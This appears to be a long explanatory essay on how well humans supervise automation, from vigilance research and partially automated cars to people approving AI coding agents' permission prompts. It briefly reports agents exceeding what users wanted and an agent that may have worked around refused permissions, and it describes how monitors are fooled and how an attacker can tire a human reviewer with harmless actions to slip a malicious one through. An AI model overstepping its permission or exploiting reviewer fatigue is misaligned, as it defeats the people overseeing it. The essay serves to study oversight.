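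Motivation seems to help much less when the problem is rarity. In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, a researcher warns that people have little voluntary control over this part of their behavior, so reminding themselves that the search is important doesn't help much. The same researcher estimated that rarity may account for about half of the cancers that radiologists miss in screening. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe's group tried seven changes to the task, including pairing up searchers and forcing slower answers. The only one that improved detection was adding bursts of practice in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right, but it also raised false alarms.

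Becker and colleagues got a similar benefit, without a measurable rise in false alarms, by scattering 50 known targets among 250 ordinary searches. Feedback was not essential. The added targets apparently worked by making targets seem more common, and they mainly helped people find similar-looking targets. If this carries over to agents, a user who practises on fake deletion commands may get better at spotting deletions but not at noticing that an agent is about to send a customer list to a stranger.

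People were less complacent when the machine's reliability varied, but a company can hardly make its product fail more often to keep customers alert. Bainbridge warned against raising the failure rate artificially, because operators would stop trusting the system. The 1993 experiment suggests that relieving supervisors of other work would help, but freeing them for that work is much of the reason for having the machine.

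Breaks and bonuses cannot replace the practice that operators need to keep their skills. Bainbridge recommended a short period of manual control in every shift or, failing that, regular training on a simulator. Because unforeseen faults can't be simulated, she argued that training for extreme situations should teach general strategies rather than specific responses. Her final irony was that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a human, may require the greatest investment in training the human, yet companies sell AI agents without requiring customers to have any training.

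### From the laboratory to real work

Participants in laboratory vigilance experiments have little at stake and did not choose the task. The psychologist Peter Hancock has argued that the vigilance decrement is largely a product of such experiments, which force people to watch something they don't care about. Hemmerich and colleagues take the criticism seriously but reply that similar declines occur in surveillance, in military monitoring and among drivers of automated cars.

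They also cite an exception, a mammography study in which readers' ability to detect signs of cancer did not fall as the session went on. These readers were looking for something that mattered. But radiologists miss more cancers when cancers are rare, so professionals may avoid a decline during a session and still miss more problems when problems are rare.

Professional searchers miss a great deal in the field, but their miss rates don't establish exactly why. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30 percent for radiologists and 95 percent for baggage screeners. Poor images, well-hidden weapons and time pressure may all contribute.

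For someone who answers an agent's permission prompts, the rarity of failures and trust in the agent seem more likely to cause problems than the half-hour limit, because each request waits until she is ready. Someone who watches a long run, ready to interrupt it, is closer to Mackworth's observers, because the next action may hide the last one before she has understood it.

### How a better agent can have a worse supervisor

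If people catch a smaller share of faults as faults become rarer, then making an agent more reliable reduces missed faults proportionally less than it reduces total faults. The table shows this effect over 100,000 actions. As before, missed faults are total faults times the share the supervisor misses. The catch rates in the first and last rows come from the baggage game and are only illustrative, since nobody has shown that they hold for agents. The 80 percent in the middle row is invented.

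| Fault rate | Faults | Catch rate | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 92% | 920 | 80 |
| 1 in 200 | 500 | 80% | 400 | 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 27% | 2.7 | 7.3 |

When the fault rate falls from one in 100 to one in 10,000, the supervisor catches a much smaller share of the faults, but the number missed still falls from 80 to about seven. This is the best reply that defenders of supervised deployment have. Even a user who approves everything would be better off than before, because an agent that makes 10 mistakes can get at most 10 through, compared with the earlier 80.

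In the middle row, the total rises instead. The agent makes half as many mistakes, but the user now misses 20 percent of them instead of 8 percent, so 100 get through. The total falls as long as the error rate shrinks by a larger factor than the share of missed mistakes grows. Halving the error rate from one in 100 helps only if the user still catches more than 84 percent of mistakes. A user who starts by missing 8 percent can miss at most 12.5 times that share, so cutting the error rate by a larger factor must reduce the total. The risk that an improvement raises the total is therefore greatest when the improvement is small and the user starts out attentive.

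The defenders assume that people use the better agent no more than the old one. If people give it 11 times as much work, the number of missed faults returns to about 80. The defenders also treat all faults as equally bad. An agent that stops making small slips but still occasionally deletes a database has a lower fault rate without being much less dangerous.

Between the first row and the last, the number of faults that users miss falls by a factor of 11, but the number they catch, and could report, falls by a factor of about 340. A developer that judged progress by its users' reports would greatly overestimate how much safer those users had become.

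A supervisor's inattention also helps attackers. In the table, the chance that a given fault gets past the supervisor rises from 8 to 73 percent as faults become rarer. An attacker who can plant a malicious instruction where the agent will read it can cause a fault deliberately, so the drop in ordinary faults does not offset the supervisor's inattention.

### A reviewer who gets tired

Asking the user about more actions is one obvious response, but it uses up her attention. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explores the trade-off in a simulation. An AI model gives each action of a coding agent a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a chosen threshold run automatically, and the rest go to a human reviewer. The reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action at the l-th review is

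r(l) = max(r_min, 1 − slope × max(0, l − C)).

C is the reviewer's capacity, the number of reviews before fatigue sets in. The slope is the reliability lost with each further review, and r_min is the minimum reliability. With C = 25, a slope of 0.02 and r_min = 0.2, the reviewer catches everything up to the 25th review. At the 50th, reliability is 1 − 0.02 × 25 = 0.5. At the 65th, it reaches 0.2 and stays there.

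Turan applied the formula to 125 actions, 83 of which Turan had labelled dangerous, meaning they needed approval or blocking. If the human reviews all 125, almost half of the reviews take place at the lowest reliability, and 57 percent of the dangerous actions get through. Under the best policy, the human reviews only 64 percent of all actions, and 42 percent of the dangerous ones get through. Some dangerous actions then run without review, but the reviewer catches a larger share of the rest. The result depends on the reviewer's capacity.

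| Capacity C | Best share to refer | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if the human reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

These figures come from a simulation with an assumed fatigue curve. Turan did not fit the curve to measurements of people and states that the advantage of referring fewer actions follows directly from it. Several other assumptions are also unlike ordinary use. Two-thirds of the actions are dangerous, so the simulation leaves out the effect of danger being rare. The reviewer never makes a mistake when fresh, which is too generous, but also never recovers from fatigue. If a break reset the count of decisions to zero, as Mackworth's results suggest it might, a reviewer who rested after every 25 decisions would catch every dangerous action she saw, and referring every action would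 be the safest policy.

Turan also simulates an attacker who hides one malicious action behind many harmless ones. Under a cautious policy that refers 88 percent of routine actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless actions tire the reviewer enough that the attack succeeds 40 percent of the time. Under a policy that refers only 26 percent, the reviewer stays fresh, and the attack fails until the attacker adds about 100 harmless actions. With about 250, it succeeds roughly 80 percent of the time under either policy.

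## What have supervised cars shown about human drivers as monitors?

Level 2 cars are a harder test of attention than a laboratory experiment, because a driver who stops watching the road can die. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit funded by US insurers, and the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) lent ordinary drivers cars fitted with cameras for a month at a time and studied how the volunteers' behavior changed as they got used to the automation.

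### A month with a car that steers

The first results came from ten drivers in Massachusetts who borrowed a Volvo S90. Its Pilot Assist system keeps the car in its lane and at a set distance from the vehicle ahead, but the driver must keep at least one hand on the wheel. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) reported that after a month these drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start. Disengagement meant handling a phone or the car's controls, or taking both hands off the wheel. IIHS later corrected errors in its video coding, which raised that figure to more than three times, and it put the rise in driving with neither hand on the wheel at 17-fold.

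*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) reanalyzed the same ten drivers, now called group A, and added 19 more. Volvo updated the software twice during the project. Group B drove with steering assistance that cut out less often, and group C also had more insistent warnings to hold the wheel. The table shows the percentage of highway driving time each group spent on distractions such as eating, grooming or holding a phone.

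| Group | Unaided, weeks 1–2 | Unaided, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Hours with Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1 | 16.8 | 5.7 | 18.8 | 1.0 |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8 | 9.6 | 7.4 | 24.7 | 0.6 |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2 | 18.7 | 31.8 | 33.7 | 7.9 |

At first, groups A and B were distracted less with Pilot Assist than when they drove unaided, perhaps because they did not yet trust it. By the second half of the month, their distraction with Pilot Assist had more than tripled. This pattern is consistent with automation complacency, but the later figures come from only 1.6 hours of driving across both groups, and the rise in group A was not statistically significant.

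The 17-fold figure also needs care because it starts from a very small base. In the 2024 analysis, group A's odds of driving with both hands off the wheel in the second half of the month were about 17 times higher with Pilot Assist than without it, and about ten times higher than with Pilot Assist in the first half. The tenfold figure starts from a very small base too, since these drivers had both hands off the wheel for 0.5 percent of their Pilot Assist time at first and 6.2 percent later.

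Group C supplied most of the data, nearly 26 hours with Pilot Assist. Throughout the month, its drivers were distracted about a third of the time they used the system, roughly twice as often as when they drove unaided. Reagan and colleagues could not tell why this group was distracted so often from the start. They had recruited its members for their highway mileage, and its training had emphasized the benefits of the automation, whereas groups A and B had heard more about its limits. Group C also had the stronger warnings, which evidently did not stop its drivers from using their hands and eyes for other things. But the groups differed in too many ways to isolate the effect of the warnings.

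The drivers also chose when to switch Pilot Assist on. Someone who wants to eat a sandwich may switch it on first, so part of the gap may reflect when people use automation rather than how automation affects them. Either way, the driver is distracted when the car most depends on supervision.

### How drivers learned to satisfy the monitor

Carmakers know that drivers stop paying attention, so most Level 2 cars monitor the driver and issue reminders. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) studied how 14 people new to partial automation responded to these reminders during a month with a Tesla Model 3. At the time, Tesla's Autopilot judged attention only by the force the driver applied to the steering wheel. If it sensed none, it showed a message and a flashing blue light on the central display. If the driver still did not respond, it added warning tones, then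 slowed the car and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

The volunteers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles. All but 72 ended at the first reminder. The mix of warnings changed over the month.

| | Week 1 | Week 4 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reminders per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 | +26% |
| Escalated warnings per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 | −64% |
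| Lockouts | 9 | 1 | −8 |

The cameras showed that the drivers had become worse supervisors, though a developer who saw only the last two rows might conclude that they had improved. Mueller and colleagues examined the first reminders and the ten seconds before and after each one. In these periods, the share of time that drivers had no hands on the wheel was 33 percentage points higher in week four than in week one. The shares of time they spent looking away from both the road and the display and doing activities unrelated to driving each rose by 9 points. After a reminder ended, they also took their hands off the wheel again about a second sooner.

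The drivers had learned how long they could ignore the road before the warnings became unpleasant. They stopped about two-thirds of the warnings by nudging the wheel, occasionally with a knee, and another 14 percent by turning a dial on it. They could do either without looking up. The reminders also drew their eyes away from traffic, because the message appeared on the central display. Drivers looked at the road 77 percent of the time just before a first reminder but only 56 percent of the time during it.

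The sensor also produced many false alarms. In about half of the first reminders for which the researchers could see the driver's hands, at least one hand was already on the wheel but not turning it hard enough for the sensor to detect. These drivers were following the rule the warning was meant to enforce, though they may not have been watching the road. They had good reason to treat a warning as something to clear rather than as a sign of danger.

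In *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), IIHS president David Harkey said that if drivers learn from a car that paying attention means nudging the wheel every few seconds, they will do exactly that. A company relies on a similar substitute for attention when it treats a click on a permission prompt as proof that the user has read it.

The Tesla study had only 14 drivers, 12 of them men, so it cannot show how common this behavior is. The researchers could not see where the driver was looking during about a third of the first reminders, often because of darkness or sunglasses. They analyzed only the moments around warnings, so they do not know how attentive drivers were over whole trips or whether the change made a crash more likely.

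### Have these systems prevented crashes?

Distracted drivers could still be safer overall if the automation prevents more crashes than their inattention causes. Adaptive cruise control, which manages speed and distance, tends to keep cars farther apart, and lane centering could stop a car from drifting off the road.

IIHS (2024) describes two attempts to measure the net effect in the same BMW and Nissan models, one by IIHS and one by its sister organization, the Highway Loss Data Institute, which analyzes insurance claims. Cars with partial automation usually also have crash-avoidance features such as automatic emergency braking, which acts only when a collision is near. Comparing these cars with cars that have neither would attribute the safety benefits of those features to partial automation. The researchers therefore asked whether partial automation further reduced crashes in cars that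 already had crash-avoidance features.

Insurance data show no clear added benefit from partial automation. Nissan Rogues with collision warnings and emergency braking had 8 percent fewer claims for damage to other vehicles, and neither adaptive cruise control nor Nissan's partial automation, ProPILOT Assist, brought a further reduction. For BMW and Mini cars, the reduction was 13 percent with warnings and emergency braking, and 25 percent when the cars also had adaptive cruise control. Partial automation brought no statistically significant further reduction.

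Jessica Cicchino of IIHS then examined police crash reports from 17 states and at first found an apparent benefit. Compared with Rogues without crash-avoidance features, those with warnings and emergency braking hit the vehicle in front 49 percent less often. The reduction was 54 percent for Rogues that also had adaptive cruise control and 62 percent for those with ProPILOT Assist. Taken at face value, these figures mean that Rogues with ProPILOT Assist had about one-sixth fewer of these crashes than those with adaptive cruise control but no ProPILOT Assist.

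If ProPILOT Assist had caused that difference, it should have been largest on highways, where people mostly use the system. Cicchino found the same difference on slower roads, where drivers have less reason to switch it on. The difference between equipped and unequipped cars was largest in the dark. Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have good headlights, which could explain at least part of the difference. Among the BMWs, partial automation had no significant effect on crashes in which a car left its lane.

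Partial automation may still have an effect that these studies missed, because neither the insurers' nor the police records show whether a driver had switched it on. Suppose people use it for a tenth of their driving and it prevents 30 percent of the crashes they would have had in that time. If crashes are spread evenly, the total falls by only 3 percent, which is easy to miss among other differences between cars. A 30 percent increase would be just as hard to detect. Cicchino's focus on highways and the relevant kinds of crash only partly solves this problem.

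The cars were also old, from model years 2013 to 2019, and newer systems may prevent more crashes. They may also make drivers less attentive. In a 2025 study by Reagan's group, cited in a federal investigation published in 2026, a carmaker's later systems steered for longer without interruption and led to considerably more distraction than its earlier ones. This is an on-road version of the problem that a better machine can have a worse supervisor. The evidence supports Harkey's description of partial automation as a convenience feature, in the sense that none of these studies demonstrated a safety benefit.

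### Two fatal crashes in hands-free cars

Ford's BlueCruise avoids one weakness of the Tesla system by using a camera on the steering column to track where drivers are looking. It lets them take their hands off the wheel on mapped highways. In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es with BlueCruise on hit stationary vehicles eight days apart, killing three people. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed both crashes in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026).

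The first crash happened at night in San Antonio, Texas. A 44-year-old man was driving at about 75 mph (120 km/h) on a lit, nearly empty highway, following directions to a charging station. A Honda had stopped in his lane. He had a clear view of the spot for about 12 seconds before reaching it, and a driver ahead of him had already changed lanes to avoid the Honda. Neither he nor his car braked or steered before the crash, which killed the Honda's driver.

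BlueCruise had warned him twice about looking away, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. The car's records show that in the last five seconds he alternated between the central screen and the road, looking at the screen for 4.0 seconds in total, never longer than 1.6 seconds at a time, and at the road for 1.0. He received no warning during that time, and the software classed him as attentive with medium to high confidence.

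The software did so because of how Ford had defined distraction. It warned drivers only after they had looked away continuously for five seconds, and a 0.2-second glance at the road restarted the count. In principle, a driver could look away for 4.8 seconds out of every five, or 96 percent of the time, without a warning.

A fifth of a second is far too short to recognize and react to a stopped car. The NTSB cites a simulator experiment in which drivers who had looked inside the car for more than 1.6 seconds took two seconds on average to respond to a hazard. It also cites a laboratory study in which people who briefly viewed driving scenes missed 57 percent of sudden, obvious hazards when only one scene in a hundred contained a hazard. Both conditions applied to the San Antonio driver, who had been looking at a screen and had little reason to expect a stationary car on an open highway.

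The car failed to stop partly because of a deliberate choice by Ford. Above 65 mph, its cruise control does not slow down for vehicles that its sensors have not detected moving. At long range, the sensors can mistake signs and bridges for stopped cars, and braking suddenly for no reason endangers the traffic behind. To reduce false alarms, Ford accepted that the system would miss more stopped cars and left the driver to deal with them. But the owner's manual did not specifically mention this limit. The driver lacked both attention and knowledge of how the system could fail, which are among Passi and Singh's conditions for effective supervision.

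In the second crash, a 23-year-old woman was driving through a work zone in Philadelphia at 3:16 a.m. The speed limit was 45 mph, and BlueCruise was holding the car at 71 to 72 mph. BlueCruise works without Ford's speed assistant, which detects speed limit signs, and the NTSB inferred that the assistant was off. Even if it had been on, its most permissive setting would have allowed 65 mph. The car hit a Hyundai whose driver had stopped to help someone with a disabled Toyota, and both of those people died.

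According to the car's records, this driver had her eyes on the road throughout the last five seconds before impact. The monitoring camera's picture from two seconds before impact shows her holding a dark, rectangular object near the top of the steering wheel. The NTSB concluded that she was probably using her phone.

To test whether the monitor would have detected phone use, investigators put another driver in the same model, matched the woman's posture and asked him to look at a phone held in that position. The software recorded that he was looking through the windshield, whether he held the phone upright or sideways. The camera, which faces the driver from the steering column, could register the direction of his gaze but not the phone in his line of sight. The test shows that a driver could use a phone undetected, but it does not prove that the woman was using hers, and the NTSB never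 gained access to it.

### Alcohol and Ford's reply

Alcohol makes the Philadelphia crash harder to interpret. The NTSB estimated the driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per deciliter, above the 0.08 legal standard for presuming impairment, and a blood test also found traces of cannabis. A driver that drunk might have hit the Hyundai even without automation, so the crash is weak evidence of how automation affects sober drivers. It does show that BlueCruise's driver monitor, which Ford had not designed to detect impairment, could rate a drunk driver as attentive.

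In San Antonio, police found no signs of intoxication in the Ford driver, though he did not have to take a toxicology test. The driver of the stopped Honda had a blood alcohol level about four times the legal limit, which may explain why the Honda was stopped in the road. It does not explain why the Ford driver, who was apparently sober, failed to see it.

Ford's spokesperson, Amy Mast, told ArcaMax that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" and that alcohol impairment was "a key factor in these incidents". Shepardson, reporting on the company's statement, writes more narrowly that one of the two Ford drivers was impaired. Ford learned of the crashes only weeks after they happened. It also promised to consider the NTSB's recommendations seriously.

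The NTSB's criticism is consistent with the absence of defects because the monitor worked as Ford had designed it, and that design allowed both drivers to stop supervising. According to CBT News, the board concluded that both crashes would still have occurred with an updated version of BlueCruise. The national road safety regulator had three open investigations into the system at the time.

The NTSB blames both crashes partly on overreliance on automation. It infers this from the drivers' behavior, but people also look at screens and drive drunk in ordinary cars. Two crashes cannot show that either driver would have been more careful without BlueCruise, or how often such crashes happen. They show more about the car's driver-monitoring system, which failed to catch two kinds of inattention within eight days, neither of which required any technical skill from the driver.

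### What better monitoring can do

IIHS began rating the safeguards in partly automated cars in March 2024. CollisionWeek (2024) reports that of the first 14 systems, from nine manufacturers, IIHS rated one acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. In IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, Mueller, who led the program, said that many cars did not adequately check whether drivers were watching the road or ready to take control. Many also gave reminders that came too late or were too weak.

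To test driver monitoring, IIHS checks how accurately the car tracks the driver's head and eyes and whether it notices someone holding a phone-shaped object. IIHS also tries to fool the system, for example by hanging a weight on the wheel. The ratings measure whether the safeguards are present and work as intended, not how many crashes they prevent. Experts disagree about how to judge these systems, and Consumer Reports' own ratings differ from IIHS's for some of the same cars.

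Euro NCAP, a European organization that rates the safety of new cars, already has stricter standards than Ford's. The NTSB compared those standards with the system in the two crashes.

| | Ford's system in the crashes | Euro NCAP's criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Warning after one long look away | 5 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Warning after many short looks away | None | 10 seconds in total within 30 |
| Look at the road that resets the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds, for repeated short looks |
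| Phone held at the top of the wheel | Not detected | Must be detected |

The NTSB estimates that the San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, well over Euro NCAP's ten-second total. A system that met Euro NCAP's criteria would probably have warned him about his repeated short glances away from the road. It might not have if he had looked back at the road for two seconds during that time, and the surviving data can't rule that out. An earlier warning also might not have kept his eyes on the road, since he had already received two warnings and soon looked away again.

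The best evidence that monitoring can change behavior comes from the Tesla study. Lockouts fell from nine in the first week to one in the fourth, and Mueller and colleagues concluded that the threat of losing Autopilot deterred prolonged misuse. But one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, and the study had no comparison group without the threat, so the researchers could not isolate its effect. The same drivers also took up more frequent, shorter distractions that did not trigger the penalty.

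Another approach, called cooperative steering, keeps the driver involved by allowing small steering corrections without switching the automation off. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports a survey in which owners of cars with this feature were 40 to 48 percent less likely than others to say they would keep their hands off the wheel. Their actual behavior may differ. BlueCruise also allows small corrections, but the San Antonio driver was using its hands-free mode and was not touching the wheel.

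In another IIHS survey, which the NTSB cites, 12 to 52 percent of owners, depending on the make, were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving. Owners who were more comfortable also reported more activities unrelated to driving. None of these surveys or month-long studies measured whether stricter monitoring reduces crashes.

### Would paid supervisors do better?

The volunteers in the Volvo and Tesla studies had received about 90 minutes of instruction, part of it on the road, and drove in cars full of cameras. The training and cameras did not keep them attentive for a month.

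Companies that test driverless cars can go much further by selecting and training their safety drivers, limiting their shifts, watching them at work and dismissing those who stop paying attention. Watching the car is also a safety driver's main job, whereas an owner is trying to get somewhere. That should help, because people in the flight simulator experiments of the 1990s monitored well when they had nothing else to do.

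Paid monitors can still become distracted. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was looking at a phone. Google had seen a milder version of the problem several years earlier, when it lent an automated highway system to its employees. Some became distracted even though Google had told them to keep watching the road and warned them that cameras would film them. The company then concentrated on cars that would not need a human to take over.

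Tesla also used paid monitors when it opened its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025. An employee sat in the front passenger seat, where they had no steering wheel or pedals. These monitors had fewer distractions than an owner but less control over the car. In January 2026 Tesla began offering some rides without them.

As with agents, the number of harms alone is not enough to judge how well the paid monitors perform. The number of takeovers is not enough either, because it excludes mistakes that the monitor missed but that happened to cause no harm, and it includes takeovers in which the car would have managed by itself.

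## Do people catch the mistakes of the AI agents they supervise?

Researchers can count what people miss more easily in software than in driving, where most lapses end without a crash and so are rarely counted. An experimenter can plant a dangerous command or faulty code in an agent's work and check whether the person supervising it responds correctly. The few experiments of this kind have found very different catch rates, depending on what the person had to judge.

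### One dangerous command

The largest of these experiments is Anthropic's comparison of human testers with the auto mode classifier. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded each tester's answer. Approving the command did no harm because only the displayed text had changed. The classifier judged the same commands.

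The testers stopped 13.6 percent of the commands, and the classifier stopped 89 percent. Anthropic also reported that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only 6 that the classifier had allowed. Subtraction gives the other cells of the table.

| | Classifier stopped it | Classifier let it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
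| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The classifier would have caught 800 of the 910 commands that the testers missed. Using both would have raised the catch rate from the classifier's 89.0 percent to 89.6 percent, because the testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands it missed.

The testers also did worse on the commands that the classifier missed, where a second check would have helped most. They stopped only 5 percent of those, compared with about 15 percent of the commands it caught. If their errors had been unrelated to the classifier's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the commands it missed. Some commands probably had fewer obvious warning signs, which made them harder for both people and software to catch. A company that adds human review after a classifier therefore can't multiply the two miss rates to work out how often both will miss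 a command.

Testers who met the dangerous command early in the session stopped it about 17 percent of the time. Those who had already answered 50 or more prompts stopped it about 5 percent of the time, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The drop fits what psychologists know about attention and rare targets. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. If hasty testers got through more prompts, part of the drop is due to their haste rather than to how long they had been working.

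Fatigue also explains less of the result than the drop suggests. Turan's simulated reviewer caught everything for the first 25 decisions and then declined, but Anthropic's testers let about 83 percent of the dangerous commands through at the start, and the long session added about 12 percentage points. Most of the misses must have some other cause. The testers may not have understood the commands, may have already had the habit of clicking "approve", or may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could matter. A break would help with none of these, and the experiment can't separate them.

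### How much weight the test can bear

With 1,053 participants, the human catch rate has a margin of error of only about two percentage points. The sponsor and the setting are better reasons for caution. Anthropic sells Claude Code and built the classifier. It published the result in the announcement that made the classifier the default. It also has a commercial interest in fewer prompts. It reports that, among its team and enterprise customers, people who use auto mode deliver about 25 percent more finished code changes.

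The choice of commands may also have favored the software. The classifier is meant to block actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems, and a clearly dangerous command is likely to be one of these. Real mistakes can be subtler. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier test on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than an employee wanted. The classifier missed 17 percent of them. In most of the misses that staff examined, it had detected the danger but wrongly counted the user as having agreed to it. Anthropic wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully.

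The testers had less reason to be careful than a real user. The code was not theirs and they had nothing to lose, whereas the programmer with the online shop would lose her customer database. But the testers were paid and knew someone was watching, which should have made them more careful than a programmer working alone. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger.

People can do much better than 13.6 percent. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 34 people without professional software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. They had to allow or deny each of 18 actions, 11 of which were needed for the day's tasks. The other 7 went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading recent bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

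Yan reports both rates needed to judge a supervisor. The participants blocked 59.6 percent of the unrequested actions (142 of 238) and only 5.9 percent of the required ones (about 22 of 374), so nearly nine in ten of their refusals were justified.

Their choices also varied sensibly with the action. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only 7 let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. An unrequested call to an airport hurts nobody, so they may have approved it deliberately. Excluding that call, the participants blocked 68 percent.

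Yan's participants had several advantages over Anthropic's testers. The prompts described in everyday language what would happen, including the recipient or the amount of money. More than a third of the actions went beyond the task, so refusing never became unusual, and 18 prompts are too few to tire anyone. A supervisor of a real agent has few of these advantages, and the two studies differ in too many ways to show which advantage matters most. Still, Yan's result is good evidence that people don't approve whatever appears in a prompt.

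### What a 97 percent approval rate means

Outside experiments, nobody knows which permission prompts users should have refused, so companies report how often users approve them. Claude Code's users approved 93 percent of prompts according to Anthropic's earlier post, and 97 percent according to the August announcement. Anthropic interprets the higher figure as a sign that many users approve prompts without reading them.

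The approval rate alone cannot establish whether people catch an agent's mistakes. Even a perfect supervisor would approve nearly every request if nearly all of them were harmless. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 requests are dangerous. A careful user might refuse all 10, along with 290 harmless requests where she would like the agent to work differently. A careless user might refuse 300 requests at random. Both would approve 97 percent of requests, but the careless user would stop only 0.3 of the 10 dangerous ones on average.

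Anthropic supports its reading by noting that users reject 39 percent of Claude's plans and 3 percent of its individual permission requests. People evidently do push back when they have a reason to. But a reasonable person might disagree with many of the choices in a plan and hardly anything in a request to run the tests, so even a careful user would reject far more plans than requests.

Many users have set the agent to run commands without asking, so they get no prompt where they could reject a dangerous one. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run this way. Most of these rules were very broad. Five percent of users allowed any shell command, and another 43 percent allowed programs such as Python that can do almost anything once they are running. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks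 switched off.

The settings make Anthropic's other field evidence harder to interpret. A model graded sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026 on how much harm the agent did and how explicitly the user had asked for it. A harm score of 7 or more, such as for deleting rows from a live database, counted as serious. Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. The rate was higher with manual approval at every level of severity.

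This comparison answers the main objection to the experiment because it covers people doing their own work with something to lose, but it has other weaknesses. Both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often ordinary sessions go wrong. Auto mode was still optional that spring, and the people who chose it may have had different tasks or more experience. And if nearly half of users had broad rules in place, some of the harmful commands in "manual" sessions may have run without anyone seeing a prompt, whereas auto mode suspends the broadest of those rules.

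The flagged sessions therefore show how the two settings performed in actual use, which is what a company choosing a default needs to know. They are weaker evidence of how well people judge the prompts they do see.

### Why developers say yes

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. About 48 percent said they read the agent's permission requests carefully, 34 percent said they skim them, and 21 percent said they approve them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

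The interviewees gave several reasons for not checking the agent's work closely. One "stopped caring" because the requests became so similar. Another found that answering a prompt every ten seconds cancelled out the time the agent was supposed to save. A third had three hours to deliver something, read none of what the agent wrote, and shipped it once it worked. Some relied on a sandbox to contain any damage, which is a sound reason if the sandbox works, so some approvals that look careless may be reasonable.

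Many developers also try to save their attention for certain requests. In the survey, 77 percent said they look harder at requests to write or delete files or to gain higher privileges, and 64 percent at requests they did not expect. Done well, this could let a person approve hundreds of harmless prompts quickly and still stop the dangerous one, but only if they recognized it at a glance. Most of Anthropic's testers approved even commands that were obviously dangerous.

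People also can't always tell whether an agent has obeyed a refusal. One interviewee turned down several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and carried on working. Salerno and colleagues point out that an agent may legitimately find another way to do a task, but the interviewee could not tell whether Codex had respected the refusals or worked around them.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about seven kinds of agent action. Sixty-four percent often approved at least one kind without close review. Twenty-one percent did so for reading passwords and other sensitive files, the lowest share of the seven, and 36 percent did so for access to the internet and connected tools, the highest.

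Developers who check an agent's code closely don't seem to check its actions much more closely than other developers do. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 percent often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of other developers, a difference that could easily be chance. Reviewing code can't make up for a careless approval, because if an agent copies a password to an outside server while fixing a bug, the finished code may show no trace of it.

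Developers who knew about the dangers were not more careful. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 percent often approved something without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. This is probably because people who are deeply involved with agents both hear about more problems and approve more without close review, not because hearing about problems makes them careless. Developers working on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported more approvals without close review for six of the seven kinds of action.

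Developers who gave their agents more freedom also did not compensate by reading the remaining prompts more closely. In 48 of 77 comparisons, greater autonomy was associated with more approvals without close review, and in none was it associated with more use of safeguards such as restricted access. But developers who inspected line-by-line lists of changes were less willing to approve four of the riskier kinds of action, including destructive commands.

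Neither survey can show how common these habits are. Both relied on volunteers, and Wu and colleagues discarded 380 of their 583 submissions, mostly because people answered too quickly. The answers are also self-reported, and it is doubtful that people know how careful they are.

### Confident and wrong

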